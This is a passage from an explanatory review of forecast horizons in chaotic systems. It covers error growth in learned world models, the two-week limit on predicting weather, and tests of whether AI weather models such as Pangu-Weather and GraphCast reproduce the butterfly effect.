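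In PushT, a simulated task where a robot pushes a block around a table, Wang found exponents close to zero. The exponents had almost no relation to how long the forecasts stayed accurate. If errors barely grow by themselves, the horizon depends mostly on the new errors the model adds.

A confidence interval around λ shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample of states, but not whether the model is right. Wang notes that a network that consistently makes the same mistake will have a narrow interval around the wrong number.

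**Directions missing from the model.** Many world models compress their observations into a smaller internal description, the *latent state*, and predict only that. A common way of training them rewards a model for predicting its next latent state and for keeping its latent states varied. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some unstable systems, a model can get a perfect score on this objective while leaving out every unstable direction. The Jacobian of such a model would show errors shrinking while the errors in the real system grew. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, a controller that used this kind of latent state failed to keep the system stable. It succeeded when the model was also trained to infer the actions that led from one latent state to a later one, since a model can't do that if it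 has discarded what the actions affect.

### How well the estimates work on learned models

Wang first tested small chaotic systems with known exponents. Three separately trained networks learned the Lorenz system, and their estimated exponents were 0.895, 0.919 and 0.977, which are 1–8% off the true value of 0.906. For the Hénon map, a two-variable chaotic system, the errors were 8–12%. The Rössler system, whose errors grow much more slowly, was harder. One of three networks gave no clean estimate, and a poorly trained one was off by about 44%.

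Wang found a more serious problem in larger systems, where a network can forecast well but greatly overestimate how fast errors grow. The test used Lorenz-96, a ring of variables, here forty, in which each one influences its neighbours, a little like weather around a circle of latitude. Wang compared a dense network, in which any variable can affect any other, with a network designed to treat every position on the ring in the same way. Both predicted the next state very accurately, and their forecasts stayed good for similar lengths of time. The second network reproduced almost the whole spectrum of exponents, but the dense network's largest exponent was about 3.4 times too big, so the horizon calculated from it was about 3.4 times too short. With 28 variables or fewer, both networks gave good estimates.

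A network can make this mistake because it is trained to predict the next state, while the exponent depends on the slopes of the function the network learns. Adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. Wang got better estimates by training the networks on sequences of several steps, but the dense network still failed at forty variables.

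Wang then tested published models from TD-MPC2, a family of agents that plan with a learned world model in simulated tasks such as walking and running. Among the first 15 models, the measured horizon was 0.83 to 1.02 times the calculated one where errors grew fastest, but the calculated horizons were less accurate across the full set of 84. The method gave no horizon for 42 models because it found no clear exponential growth in their errors. Forecasts from 13 of these mostly stayed accurate, but forecasts from the other 29 went wrong because of the models' own one-step errors. For the remaining 42 models, the calculated horizon was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured one in only 11 cases, and forecasts typically lasted a third to a half as long as calculated.

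Much of this comes from how Wang calculates the horizon. For a tolerance δ, the calculated horizon is ln(1/δ)/λ, the time an error of size δ takes to grow to 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, that is the time an error takes to grow fivefold. But the measured horizon is the time a forecast takes to reach an error of 0.2, which depends on how large the model's first errors are. The two horizons match if the first error is around 0.04. If the first error is close to 0.2, the forecast fails almost immediately, whatever λ is. The calculation also gives a longer horizon for a stricter tolerance, which can't be right for a forecast that has to stay within that tolerance.

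Wang reaches a similar conclusion. Among the 15 models whose forecasts lasted at least five steps, the measured horizon was typically 0.94 times the calculated one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wang chose the five-step cutoff after seeing the results, and selecting models with long measured horizons raises the ratio.

The clearest failure was with V-JEPA 2-AC, a much larger robot world model from Meta. Its exponent of about 0.18 gave a horizon of 9 steps at a tolerance of 0.2, but on forty recordings of a real robot, the typical error was already 0.63 after one step. The tolerance may have been unsuitable, since this model's internal state normally moves by about 0.68 per step. Still, anyone relying on the exponent alone would have trusted a forecast that never met the tolerance. Across TD-MPC2 versions with between 1 million and 317 million parameters, calculated horizons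 didn't steadily get closer to measured ones as size increased, though Wang had only one model of each size.

### Can an agent work out its own horizon?

An estimated exponent describes average behaviour, and a safety case may need a guarantee. Wang derives one from a limit on how far the model can stretch an error at any state. Using ordinary distance, this limit is often much too pessimistic, as with the factor of four in the logistic map. But the distance between two states can be measured in different ways. In the logistic map, if one measures errors in the angle θ instead of in x, every step exactly doubles them. Wang's method looks for a measure of distance that evens out the stretching like this. If no step stretches an error by more than a factor Λ in the new measure, the guaranteed horizon is

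T = ( ln(δ/ε) − ½ ln κ ) / ln Λ

rounded down to a whole step. Here κ is the cost of converting between the new measure and ordinary distance. The guarantee applies to errors small enough for the Jacobian to describe.

Wang's method worked well on the cat map, a chaotic system that stretches errors by the same factor, about 2.6, everywhere. For networks trained on that map, the guaranteed growth rate was only 17–26% above the true one. On the Hénon map, the guaranteed rate was about three times too high. The method detected that the guarantee was too loose and switched to a statistical estimate, which gave a horizon of 10 steps when the true one was 13. For learned models of the Lorenz, Rössler and Lorenz-96 systems, it couldn't produce a useful guarantee. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) describes the same gap in engineering, where older simplified models had certified horizons of tens of seconds,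 while learned latent models can run much longer but without a certificate.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) argues that an agent can't compute its own horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. The title refers to two limits, one on what a consistent system of reasoning can prove, which Kurt Gödel established in 1931, and one that chaos sets on prediction. Ganguly defines an agent's horizon as the longest time for which its forecast stays within the tolerance from every possible starting state. To find it, the agent would have to prove something about all of those states and about its own predictor. Ganguly compares this to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved that no program can solve.

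The word "arbitrary" matters because a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. No single program can decide whether every other program stops, but it is easy to prove that many particular programs do. Similarly, Wang's results for the cat map show that software can calculate a guaranteed horizon for a particular learned model from the model itself. The guaranteed horizon doesn't have to be the exact maximum. If a decision requires a forecast of eight steps, an agent can rely on one it can prove is good for ten, even if the forecast would really have lasted thirteen. When Wang's method can't find a useful guarantee, it reports this, which is compatible with Ganguly's conclusion.

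Ganguly's proof is also only a sketch. It mentions the halting problem but doesn't show how to turn an arbitrary program into a chaotic environment whose horizon would reveal whether the program stops. Without that step, the impossibility result is plausible but not established. For a fully known system on a bounded range of states, a computer can often calculate limits on how fast errors grow.

In practice, an agent rarely knows the real system exactly. Wang's guarantee covers how errors grow inside the learned model, so it can hold even when that model is inaccurate. The agent can examine the model's Jacobian on its own, but it can measure its one-step errors only by comparing its forecasts with what actually happens.

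## Asking whether better data would extend the horizon

If errors grew at a steady exponential rate, each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting data would extend the forecast horizon by the same amount of time, so an agent with good enough instruments could always forecast as far ahead as it needed. In the atmosphere, this seems to hold up to a certain accuracy, beyond which even enormous improvements add only hours.

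Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, distinguish two limits. The *practical limit* is how far ahead forecasters can predict with realistic errors in their models and data. The *intrinsic limit* is how far ahead they could predict if both were nearly perfect. Better models and observations have already extended the practical limit a long way. ECMWF's single forecasts were useful up to about 7 days ahead in the late 1980s and at best about 10 days ahead thirty years later. For Atlantic tropical cyclones, five-day track forecasts in 2016 had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts in 1990. No instrument or computer can extend the intrinsic limit, so anyone deciding whether to pay for better data needs to know how far the practical limit still falls short of it.

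### Lorenz in 1963 and in 1969

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a system in which better data always helps, and later one in which it eventually stops helping. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) introduced the first, now called the Lorenz system, as a simple model of convection. Its Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9, so a tenfold cut in the starting error extends the forecast by about 2.5 units of the model's time. The gain is the same whether the error is a tenth or a billionth, so a forecaster can see as far ahead as they like by making the error small enough.

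In 1969 Lorenz argued that when a fluid has motions of many sizes, better data can't extend forecasts past a fixed limit. Palmer (2024) explains why in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position and strength of a large low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies below the clouds double faster still. Suppose a weather model divides the air into boxes 10 km wide, ignores everything that happens inside each box, and produces forecasts that last 7 days. Halving the width of the boxes removes some of the error, but the rest is in smaller motions, where it might grow twice as fast. In that case, the forecast gains only 3.5 days. If the pattern continues, the next halving gains 1.75 days, and no number of further halvings can take the forecast past 14 days.

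In its narrow sense, the *butterfly effect* means that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so the reliable horizon stays finite however small the first error is. The name comes from a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. His 1963 model, which popular accounts usually connect with the effect, doesn't show it in this sense because the model has no small scales from which an error could spread to larger ones. His 1969 model, with numbers chosen to resemble the Earth's atmosphere, gave a horizon of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

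### Why infinitely many steps can take a finite time

Whether the total is finite depends on how a flow divides its energy between large and small swirls, which physicists call its *energy spectrum*. Lutsko (2019), in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?*, works through a derivation of this kind. Let k be the *wavenumber*, which doubles whenever the size of a swirl halves, and suppose that the energy E(k) falls off as k^(−p). Swirls near wavenumber k have a typical speed proportional to √(k E(k)), which is k^((1−p)/2). The time a swirl takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, so it is proportional to

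k^(−1) / k^((1−p)/2) = k^(−(3−p)/2)

Assume that an error needs about one turnover to spread to swirls twice as large. In three-dimensional turbulence p is 5/3, which makes the exponent −2/3. Each halving of size therefore multiplies the time for one step by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If error takes a time τ to reach the largest scale from the one below it, an error that starts at an infinitely small scale reaches the largest after

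T = τ (1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + …) = τ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ

With τ = 5 days, the steps take 5 days, 3.1 days, 2 days, 1.25 days and so on, and T is 13.5 days. If the largest motions are 10,000 km across, halving that size ten times gives about 10 km, and an error that starts at that scale takes 13.4 days to grow to the largest scale. Observing everything smaller than 10 km as well would extend the horizon by about three hours.

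If p is 3, the exponent is zero and every step takes the same time, so each halving of the scale at which errors start adds another five days. The series τ + τ + τ + … has no finite sum. If the spectrum is steeper, small swirls turn more slowly than large ones and better data helps even more. A finite limit therefore requires a spectrum shallower than k^(−3).

*Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) reports that the atmosphere's energy spectrum is close to k^(−3) for large weather systems and close to k^(−5/3) for the smaller motions around storms. An error takes about the same time to spread from each scale to the next larger one in the k^(−3) range, but in the k^(−5/3) range these times shrink geometrically toward smaller scales. The total time is therefore finite however small the initial error, so the k^(−5/3) range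 is enough to impose a limit on prediction.

An exact model with an exactly correct starting state could forecast forever, since nothing in these equations is random. Palmer calls this a singular limit, because the horizon stays near two weeks as the error shrinks and becomes infinite only when the error is exactly zero. As of 2024, according to Palmer, nobody knew whether the full equations of fluid flow strictly have this property. In real air, viscosity smooths out motions smaller than about a millimetre, so the chain of scales ends there. A step at that size takes about a tenth of a second by the calculation above. Each further cut in error by the same factor would again add a constant amount of time, but far too little to matter.

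### Where the two-week figure comes from

*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists early estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted: 7 days from 1957, 10 days from 1967 and about 14 days from Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure back further, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early simulation of the global atmosphere. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* identifies the simulation as the Mintz–Arakawa model and describes the two weeks as an extrapolation from the doubling time.

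An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks. If errors of every size doubled at that rate, starting data ten times more accurate would extend the horizon by more than 16 days, so the five-day figure doesn't imply any intrinsic limit. The figure also turned out to be too high. Judt notes that the estimated doubling time fell as models became more realistic, and has settled at between 1.2 and 1.7 days.

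To estimate the intrinsic limit, researchers run a model twice from almost identical states and treat one run as the truth, which removes model error from the comparison. Judt did this with a global model whose grid cells were about 4 km wide, fine enough to simulate large storm clouds directly. At the start, the two runs differed only by random temperature noise of about 0.01°C. The difference grew first in storm clouds, where it initially doubled in less than an hour. Its growth slowed steadily over two days as it spread to larger motions. For the next eleven days or so, it doubled about every 1.6 days, the pace of large weather systems.

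By day 17 the two runs differed as much as the weather on two randomly chosen days. Only one of the three pairs of runs was long enough to reach this point, so Judt gives the limit as two to three weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, the difference was still growing after 20 days. Judt also estimates that getting every scale right except for tiny noise, rather than only the large weather systems, would extend forecasts by at most two days.

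Even here the horizon depends on what one wants to predict. After seven and a half days, both runs contained a typhoon of similar shape in almost the same place, although their small-scale winds had little in common. A point-by-point comparison of the runs would not show this agreement.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much further ahead weather could be forecast if errors in the starting data were cut tenfold. They ran ECMWF's model, with grid boxes about 9 km wide, from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made ten 20-day forecasts whose starting states differed by the errors typical of current observations, and ten more with differences a tenth as large. With current errors, the forecasts differed from one another as much as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days. With the smaller errors, this took 14 to 15 days. Measured by anomaly correlation,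 forecasts stayed useful for about 10 days with current errors and 13 to 15 days with the smaller ones.

One of the improved forecasts shows how completely the information disappears. In early January 2016, much of northern Europe was more than 5°C colder than normal. A 15-day forecast for that time, started from ECMWF's best estimate of the initial state, missed the cold. The forecast with slightly altered data predicted mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly above normal.

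Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting current errors by 20% would gain one day and halving them would gain two. If errors doubled every two days whatever their size, a tenfold cut would gain 6.6 days, but in the simulations it gained three to five. They describe the growth with the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum, α is the growth rate in large weather systems, and β is the error that fast small-scale processes such as convection keep adding. When ε is moderate, the αε term dominates and growth is exponential. When ε is close to zero, β dominates, and the error grows at nearly the same initial speed however small it is. On this equation, reducing the errors much further would add perhaps hours or minutes.

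That last prediction rests on the equation, because Zhang and colleagues simulated only two sizes of error. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, tested errors at 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of their current size. They used a coarser 40 km model with a random component to represent storm clouds, and ran it for 31 days from each of twelve starting dates. Reducing the errors could extend the forecast horizon by four to five days, and nearly all of that gain came from the first 90% reduction, so forecasters still have much to gain from better data. They also found that rapid error growth in clouds sets the intrinsic limit but hardly matters, on average, at today's error levels.

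Buizza and Leutbecher found that probability forecasts from ensembles stayed better than climatology for 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and region, without any averaging over time. This is consistent with the shorter limits found by Judt and by Zhang and colleagues, which apply to single forecasts. Buizza and Leutbecher used real forecasts with imperfect models and data, so the intrinsic limit for those probabilities must be at least as long as the horizon they measured.

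Smaller weather features become unpredictable sooner. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the intrinsic limit for predicting winds about 5 km up is less than 10 days for features smaller than 1,000 km, less than 5 days for those smaller than 400 km and less than 3 days for those smaller than 200 km. They expect rainfall at a given moment to be even harder to predict. The operators at Lake Mendocino need four to seven days' notice of heavy rain, so they may never get a reliable forecast that far ahead of exactly when and where each downpour will fall. They might still get a reliable forecast of the storm's total rainfall, which depends more on the large weather system carrying the rain.

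### The dispute over the 1969 model

Rotunno and Snyder's *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008) describes an inconsistency in Lorenz's 1969 calculation. Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized the results for a k^(−5/3) spectrum, even at the scale of large weather systems, where theory and observations support k^(−3). A k^(−3) spectrum at every scale would remove the limit. Vonich and Hakim cite another objection, which Lorenz later accepted, that the model leaves out friction and the process by which temperature differences between warm and cold regions feed storms.

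Some researchers also doubt that errors spread step by step from small scales to large ones. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) used equations for frictionless two-dimensional flow and found that interactions among many scales can make large motions more predictable. Judt saw errors grow at all scales at once, even during the first two days, when their growth otherwise resembled k^(−5/3) turbulence. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied ensemble forecasts of two winter storms in which most of the initial error was already in the largest motions. They concluded that such errors may often limit regional weather forecasts, even without a cascade from the smallest scales.

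These objections weaken the 1969 model's estimate of the limit in days. They cast much less doubt on the idea that the gains from better data eventually dwindle, because later simulations that include storms and friction show the same thing. In *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* (2016), Sun and Zhang simulated a developing weather system with and without moist convection, the rising of damp air that produces storm clouds. In dry air, reducing the starting error kept improving the forecast without limit. In moist air with strong convection, errors grew rapidly from small scales to large ones, and the improvement stopped.

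All this evidence comes from models, since nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned Zhang and colleagues' methods and experiments, prompting the *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). Zhang and colleagues think finer models will probably contain more fast-growing errors, which would make the true limit shorter than their estimate, but they don't rule out a longer one. Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit more directly, with 30-day hindcasts from the AI weather model GraphCast, but they chose the starting conditions using knowledge of the weather that followed.

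### Running the test on another system

An engineer with a good simulator can find out whether better data would keep extending the horizon.

1. Choose the quantity to predict and the tolerance, as the decision requires.
2. Run the simulator twice with the same random draws, as when estimating λ, but with a starting error about as large as that of the present sensors. Record how long the two runs stay within the tolerance of each other, averaged over many starting states.
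3. Repeat with errors ten, a hundred and a thousand times smaller, and further if the computer's precision allows.
4. Compare how much time each tenfold cut adds.

The table compares two invented systems. In the first, errors of every size double every two days. In the second, an error one-tenth the size has a growth rate 3.2 times as high.

| Starting error as a share of the tolerance | Horizon with a constant growth rate | Horizon when smaller errors grow faster |
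|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6.6 days | 9.6 days |
| 1/100 | 13.3 days | 12.6 days |
| 1/1,000 | 19.9 days | 13.6 days |
| 1/10,000 | 26.6 days | 13.9 days |
| Approaching zero | no limit | 14 days |

The second column of horizons follows from a general rule. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* proposes that any chaotic system has a finite horizon if its growth rate rises fast enough as errors shrink. For example, suppose the growth rate is c/ε^b, where c and b are positive constants. The time an error takes to grow from ε to the tolerance δ is then

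T = (δ^b − ε^b) / (bc)

As ε approaches zero, T approaches its upper limit, δ^b/(bc). The table uses b = ½, δ = 1 and c = 1/7 per day.

**The limit won't show if the test stops too early.** In the study by Selz and colleagues, the change came only after they cut current errors by about 90%. An engineer who tried only 20% and 50% cuts would see substantial gains and might expect them to continue. The test therefore has to include errors well below any the sensors could plausibly reach.

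**The simulator has to include the small, fast processes.** Sun and Zhang's dry simulation would appear to have no intrinsic limit, because it lacks the storms that create the limit. Learned models can mislead in the same way. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that small errors grow at a steady exponential rate in AI weather models trained in the usual way, whereas physics-based models show the butterfly effect. Running the test on one of these AI models would wrongly indicate that better data always helps.

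**An exponent measured from tiny errors can make the horizon look far too short.** Judt's smallest errors doubled in under an hour. At that rate, an error would grow a thousandfold within ten hours, but at the later rate of one doubling every 1.6 days, it would take 16 days. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* shows that when the tolerance is large, the fast small scales stop mattering and the horizon formula heavily underestimates the horizon. Measuring the horizon directly at the required tolerance avoids this mistake.

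**Randomness can also limit the horizon.** Repeating the test with different random draws in the two runs shows how long the forecast would last if the starting state were known perfectly but future disturbances were not. If this horizon is barely longer than the current one, better sensors won't help, even in a system that isn't chaotic.

Neither the two-week figure nor the factor of 0.63, which comes from the energy spectrum of turbulence, carries over to other environments. Colliding balls and the logistic map have no hierarchy of ever faster small motions, so each improvement in the starting data keeps adding the same number of bounces or steps. A robot working in turbulent air or water may face a limit like the atmosphere's, though on its own timescale. Economies and societies also have fast small events inside slow large ones, but that alone doesn't show that forecast errors grow in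 the way such a limit requires, and nobody has a simulator accurate enough to settle the question. Past forecasts offer weaker evidence, because a horizon that has barely moved despite much better data could reflect either an intrinsic limit or a poor model.

Software is unusual because an agent can sometimes copy the complete state of a deterministic program and run the copy. The starting error is then zero, which is impossible for the atmosphere, and the copy predicts the program perfectly as long as both receive the same inputs. If the program takes input from users, a network or anything else outside the copy, the agent has to forecast that input too.

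## Checking whether a learned model's errors grow as they do in reality

Most agents can't copy the world they act in, so they have to study error growth in a learned model of it. This is useful only if errors grow in the model as they do in reality. Weather is a good test case because AI models now forecast it about as well as physics-based models do, and researchers can start both kinds from the same state.

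### How an AI weather model makes a forecast

Developers train most AI weather models on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF made by continually correcting a weather model with observations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the usual method:

1. Take about 40 years of ERA5. Each state is a set of global maps showing temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at several heights.
2. Pair each state with the one that followed it a fixed time later, usually 6 to 24 hours.
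3. Adjust a neural network until it predicts the second state of each pair from the first with as small an average error as possible.
4. To make a forecast, give the network the current state and run a rollout from it.

An AI model that advances 24 hours at a time makes a ten-day forecast in ten steps, while a physics-based model uses steps of seconds or minutes. The AI model's training data leave out whatever happens between its steps or inside its grid boxes.

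Pangu-Weather, an AI model published in 2023, consists of four separate networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Forecasts get less accurate as the steps get shorter, so the model is designed to use the 24-hour network as often as possible and the others for the remaining hours. A 56-hour forecast takes two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps.

### Making the starting error ever smaller

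To check an AI weather model, researchers run forecasts from increasingly similar starting states and see whether smaller differences grow faster, as they do in physics-based models. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports this check on the AI model Pangu-Weather. Differences as large as today's uncertainty about the starting state grew roughly as they do in physics-based models, but tiny differences grew far too slowly. This slow growth wrongly implies that better data could extend forecasts without limit.

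Three years later, Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models with very different designs. They started every forecast on 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America, from states that differed by only 0.1% of the present uncertainty in starting states. For comparison they used ICON, a German physics-based model. With grid cells 2.5 km wide, the variance between ICON's wind forecasts rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, so the typical difference in wind rose about 300-fold. After two days the growth had slowed to about one doubling a day.

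In Pangu-Weather and a much larger model called Aurora, the differences grew at the slow rate from the start. GraphCast and GenCast showed some fast early growth, which seemed more realistic. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM also showed it on graphics processors, but it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors.

The fast growth came from numerical noise. AI models often calculate with fewer digits on graphics processors, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences being tested. ICON's forecasts first diverged where it was raining, whereas in the noisy AI models small differences appeared roughly evenly around the globe. At small scales, these differences stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level real differences would reach.

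The noise can even create a false limit. Selz and Craig ran 45-day forecasts with ten sizes of starting difference, from 100% of present uncertainty down to 0.1%, and recorded how long the spread took to reach a quarter of its maximum. In ICON, the time levelled off at 12 to 13 days as the starting difference shrank. In the models without noise, it kept increasing by the same amount for each equal reduction in the starting difference. In GraphCast, it levelled off at about 15 days on a graphics processor and 17 days on an ordinary processor. Someone who saw only the GraphCast result might have concluded that the model had learned the butterfly effect.

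Anyone running this check on another learned model should first rule out noise. Two runs from exactly the same state should stay identical. Even if they do, rounding errors may appear once the states differ slightly, so it's worth repeating the test at higher numerical precision or on a different type of processor.

### What the training data leave out

Selz and Craig think the main cause is errors in the training data. ERA5 and similar records differ from the true weather by about as much as the starting states of today's forecasts do, a thousand times more than the differences in the test. A network trained on such data cannot learn what a much smaller difference would do. Selz and Craig doubt that smooth maps are the cause, because ICON still showed the effect with an 80 km grid, which made its maps about as smooth as those of most AI models.

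Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose a broader cause, *coarse-graining*, which means removing small scales, fast changes or some of the variables from the data a model learns from. To test this on data without observation errors, they used output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, and from a two-scale version of Lorenz-96, the ring of variables that Wang used to test estimated exponents. AI models trained on PlaSim output also lacked the butterfly effect, so errors in the observations can't be the only cause.

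The two-scale system has 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale processes such as clouds. The fast variables change about ten times as quickly, and the two groups influence each other. One unit of the system's time corresponds to about five days of weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks of the same size and design, all to minimize squared error. Half learned from the slow variables alone and half from all 264. The networks' time steps were one, five or ten times as long as those of the program that generated the data. For each combination of variables and step length, one network learned to predict the next state and another the previous state.

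They then measured how fast tiny errors grew in the slow variables:

| System | Lyapunov exponent per time unit | Doubling time in weather terms |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network trained on all variables, shortest steps | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables only, shortest steps | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables only, longest steps | 2.81 | 30 hours |

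For networks trained on only the slow variables with the longest steps, the setup closest to how developers train AI weather models, the exponent was about an eighth of the true value. Leaving out the fast variables accounts for nearly all of this gap, because lengthening the steps made little further difference. The estimates vary between starting states, with a standard deviation of 6.3 for the true equations, but the gap is much larger. The networks trained on all variables with short steps also showed something like the butterfly effect, with smaller errors growing faster. This is evidence against another common explanation, that training on squared error removes the effect by blurring the forecasts.

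A second check is to have networks predict the past. Friction and mixing make many different pasts lead to almost the same present, so small errors should grow very quickly when a model runs backwards. In Lorenz's 1963 system, they grow 16 times faster backwards than forwards. Yet a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on ERA5 could usefully predict 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. In the two-scale system, networks trained on the slow variables with long steps could predict the past, while those trained on complete data failed, as they should. A learned model that runs backwards easily is probably missing some of the processes that make the real system irreversible.

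### Why leaving things out can improve a forecast

The network trained on complete data was more realistic but forecast the slow variables less accurately. After 4.5 days, its errors were about seven times as large as those of the network trained on slow variables with long steps.

Suppose a passing storm will push a large weather system one unit east or one unit west, with equal and unpredictable chances. A model that leaves out storms can learn the average push, which is zero, and will be wrong by one unit every time. A model that simulates storms will produce a push in one direction. It will be exactly right half the time and wrong by two units the other half, so its root-mean-square error is √2, or about 1.41, which is larger even though the model is more realistic. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI weather models are surprisingly accurate largely because they learn the average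 effect of small, fast processes without simulating them.

Faster error growth may not explain the whole sevenfold difference, though. With the shortest steps, the network trained on all variables already had an error of 0.038 in the slow variables after one step, compared with 0.0056 for the network trained on the slow variables alone. The network trained on all variables had to predict 264 numbers instead of 8 with hidden layers of the same size, so it may have done worse partly because its task was harder.

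Comparing two runs of a coarse-grained model doesn't reveal how fast its real errors grow, because both runs leave out the same small, fast processes. In Zhang and colleagues' equation for error growth, β is the error that these processes keep adding. The two runs diverge as if β were zero, but storms still disturb the real atmosphere, so the forecast's true error includes β.

The table shows the consequences in an invented system where errors double every two days and small processes add an error of 1.7% of the tolerance each day.

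| Starting error as a share of the tolerance | Horizon that two model runs suggest | Real horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6.6 days | 5.6 days |
| 1/100 | 13.3 days | 8.3 days |
| 1/1,000 | 19.9 days | 8.7 days |
| Approaching zero | no limit | 8.8 days |

The model's own sensitivity gives nearly the right answer when the starting error is large, but it can be badly wrong when the starting error is small. Selz and Craig similarly see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, because today's starting errors are still large. They think it could matter in rare situations where small-scale errors spread quickly, such as severe storms over North America or a tropical cyclone moving into the middle latitudes.

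### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in the four official Pangu-Weather networks, without further training. They ran each network on its own instead of using the 24-hour network for most steps. With 24-hour steps, tiny differences grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. As the steps got shorter, small differences grew faster, and with 1-hour steps the growth came close to ICON's. But the anomaly correlation then fell to 0.6 after 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for 24-hour steps.

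The drop in accuracy has at least two possible causes. Existing errors may grow faster in the 1-hour network, or it may accumulate more new errors, since each step adds one and it takes 48 steps to reach its limit, compared with about nine for the 24-hour network. This experiment can't separate the two effects.

The fast growth also isn't fully realistic. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call it "butterfly-like" because it doesn't reliably begin where it rains. Some of it comes from the 1-hour network becoming unstable near the poles. They left out latitudes beyond 60 degrees when comparing growth rates. They also confirmed that runs from identical states stayed identical, which rules out noise that varies from run to run.

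### Models that produce their own ensembles

Some newer AI models draw random numbers to produce many possible forecasts from one starting state. Their developers train them to produce a realistic range of outcomes, so one might expect their errors to grow more realistically. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of these models (GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For each, they analysed 50 five-day forecasts from 26 June 2021, the date that Selz and Craig used.

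In all four models, the differences between forecasts moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as in the real atmosphere. After the first 12 hours, differences in patterns thousands of kilometres across grew at about the same rate as in ECMWF's ensemble. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models still reproduce the fast early growth at small scales poorly.

The evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At scales of about 400 km, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the variance in ECMWF's ensemble. The variance then fell for several hours and levelled off, when it should have risen quickly. The other three models began with about as much variance as ECMWF's ensemble. That variance was already at its maximum for that scale and had no room to grow, so the experiment couldn't show whether smaller differences would have grown fast enough in those models. Testing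 this requires much smaller starting differences, which Selz and Craig used.

Chen and colleagues also tracks how energy moved between scales. In ECMWF's ensemble, small motions lost energy over the five days. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, small motions gained energy, although both models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale. A forecast map can therefore look right even if the model handles the exchange between small and large motions wrongly. These results don't establish whether the spread of such an ensemble matches its actual errors.

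### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Drawing on AI models, Vonich and Hakim instead argue that the missing fast error growth may not be a fault, because large weather patterns may depend only weakly on small-scale errors. If so, the real atmosphere could be predictable for much longer than two weeks.

Their evidence comes from changing GraphCast's starting states. They ran a forecast, compared it with what ERA5 shows happened, and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would have altered the error. They then adjusted the starting state and repeated this many times. At first they fitted only two days of weather, then extended the period three days at a time up to 14 days.

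Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. After ten days the squared error was on average 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, which means the typical error was about 63% smaller. The squared error fell by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used higher numerical precision and fitted 32 days. The anomaly correlation for the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and it remained significantly better than in ordinary forecasts for 33 days.

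The changes to the starting states were no larger than typical errors in weather analyses. Vonich and Hakim show that such starting states exist for GraphCast, but finding them required information about the following weeks' weather, which a forecaster doesn't yet have. They say that finding them in real time remains an open problem.

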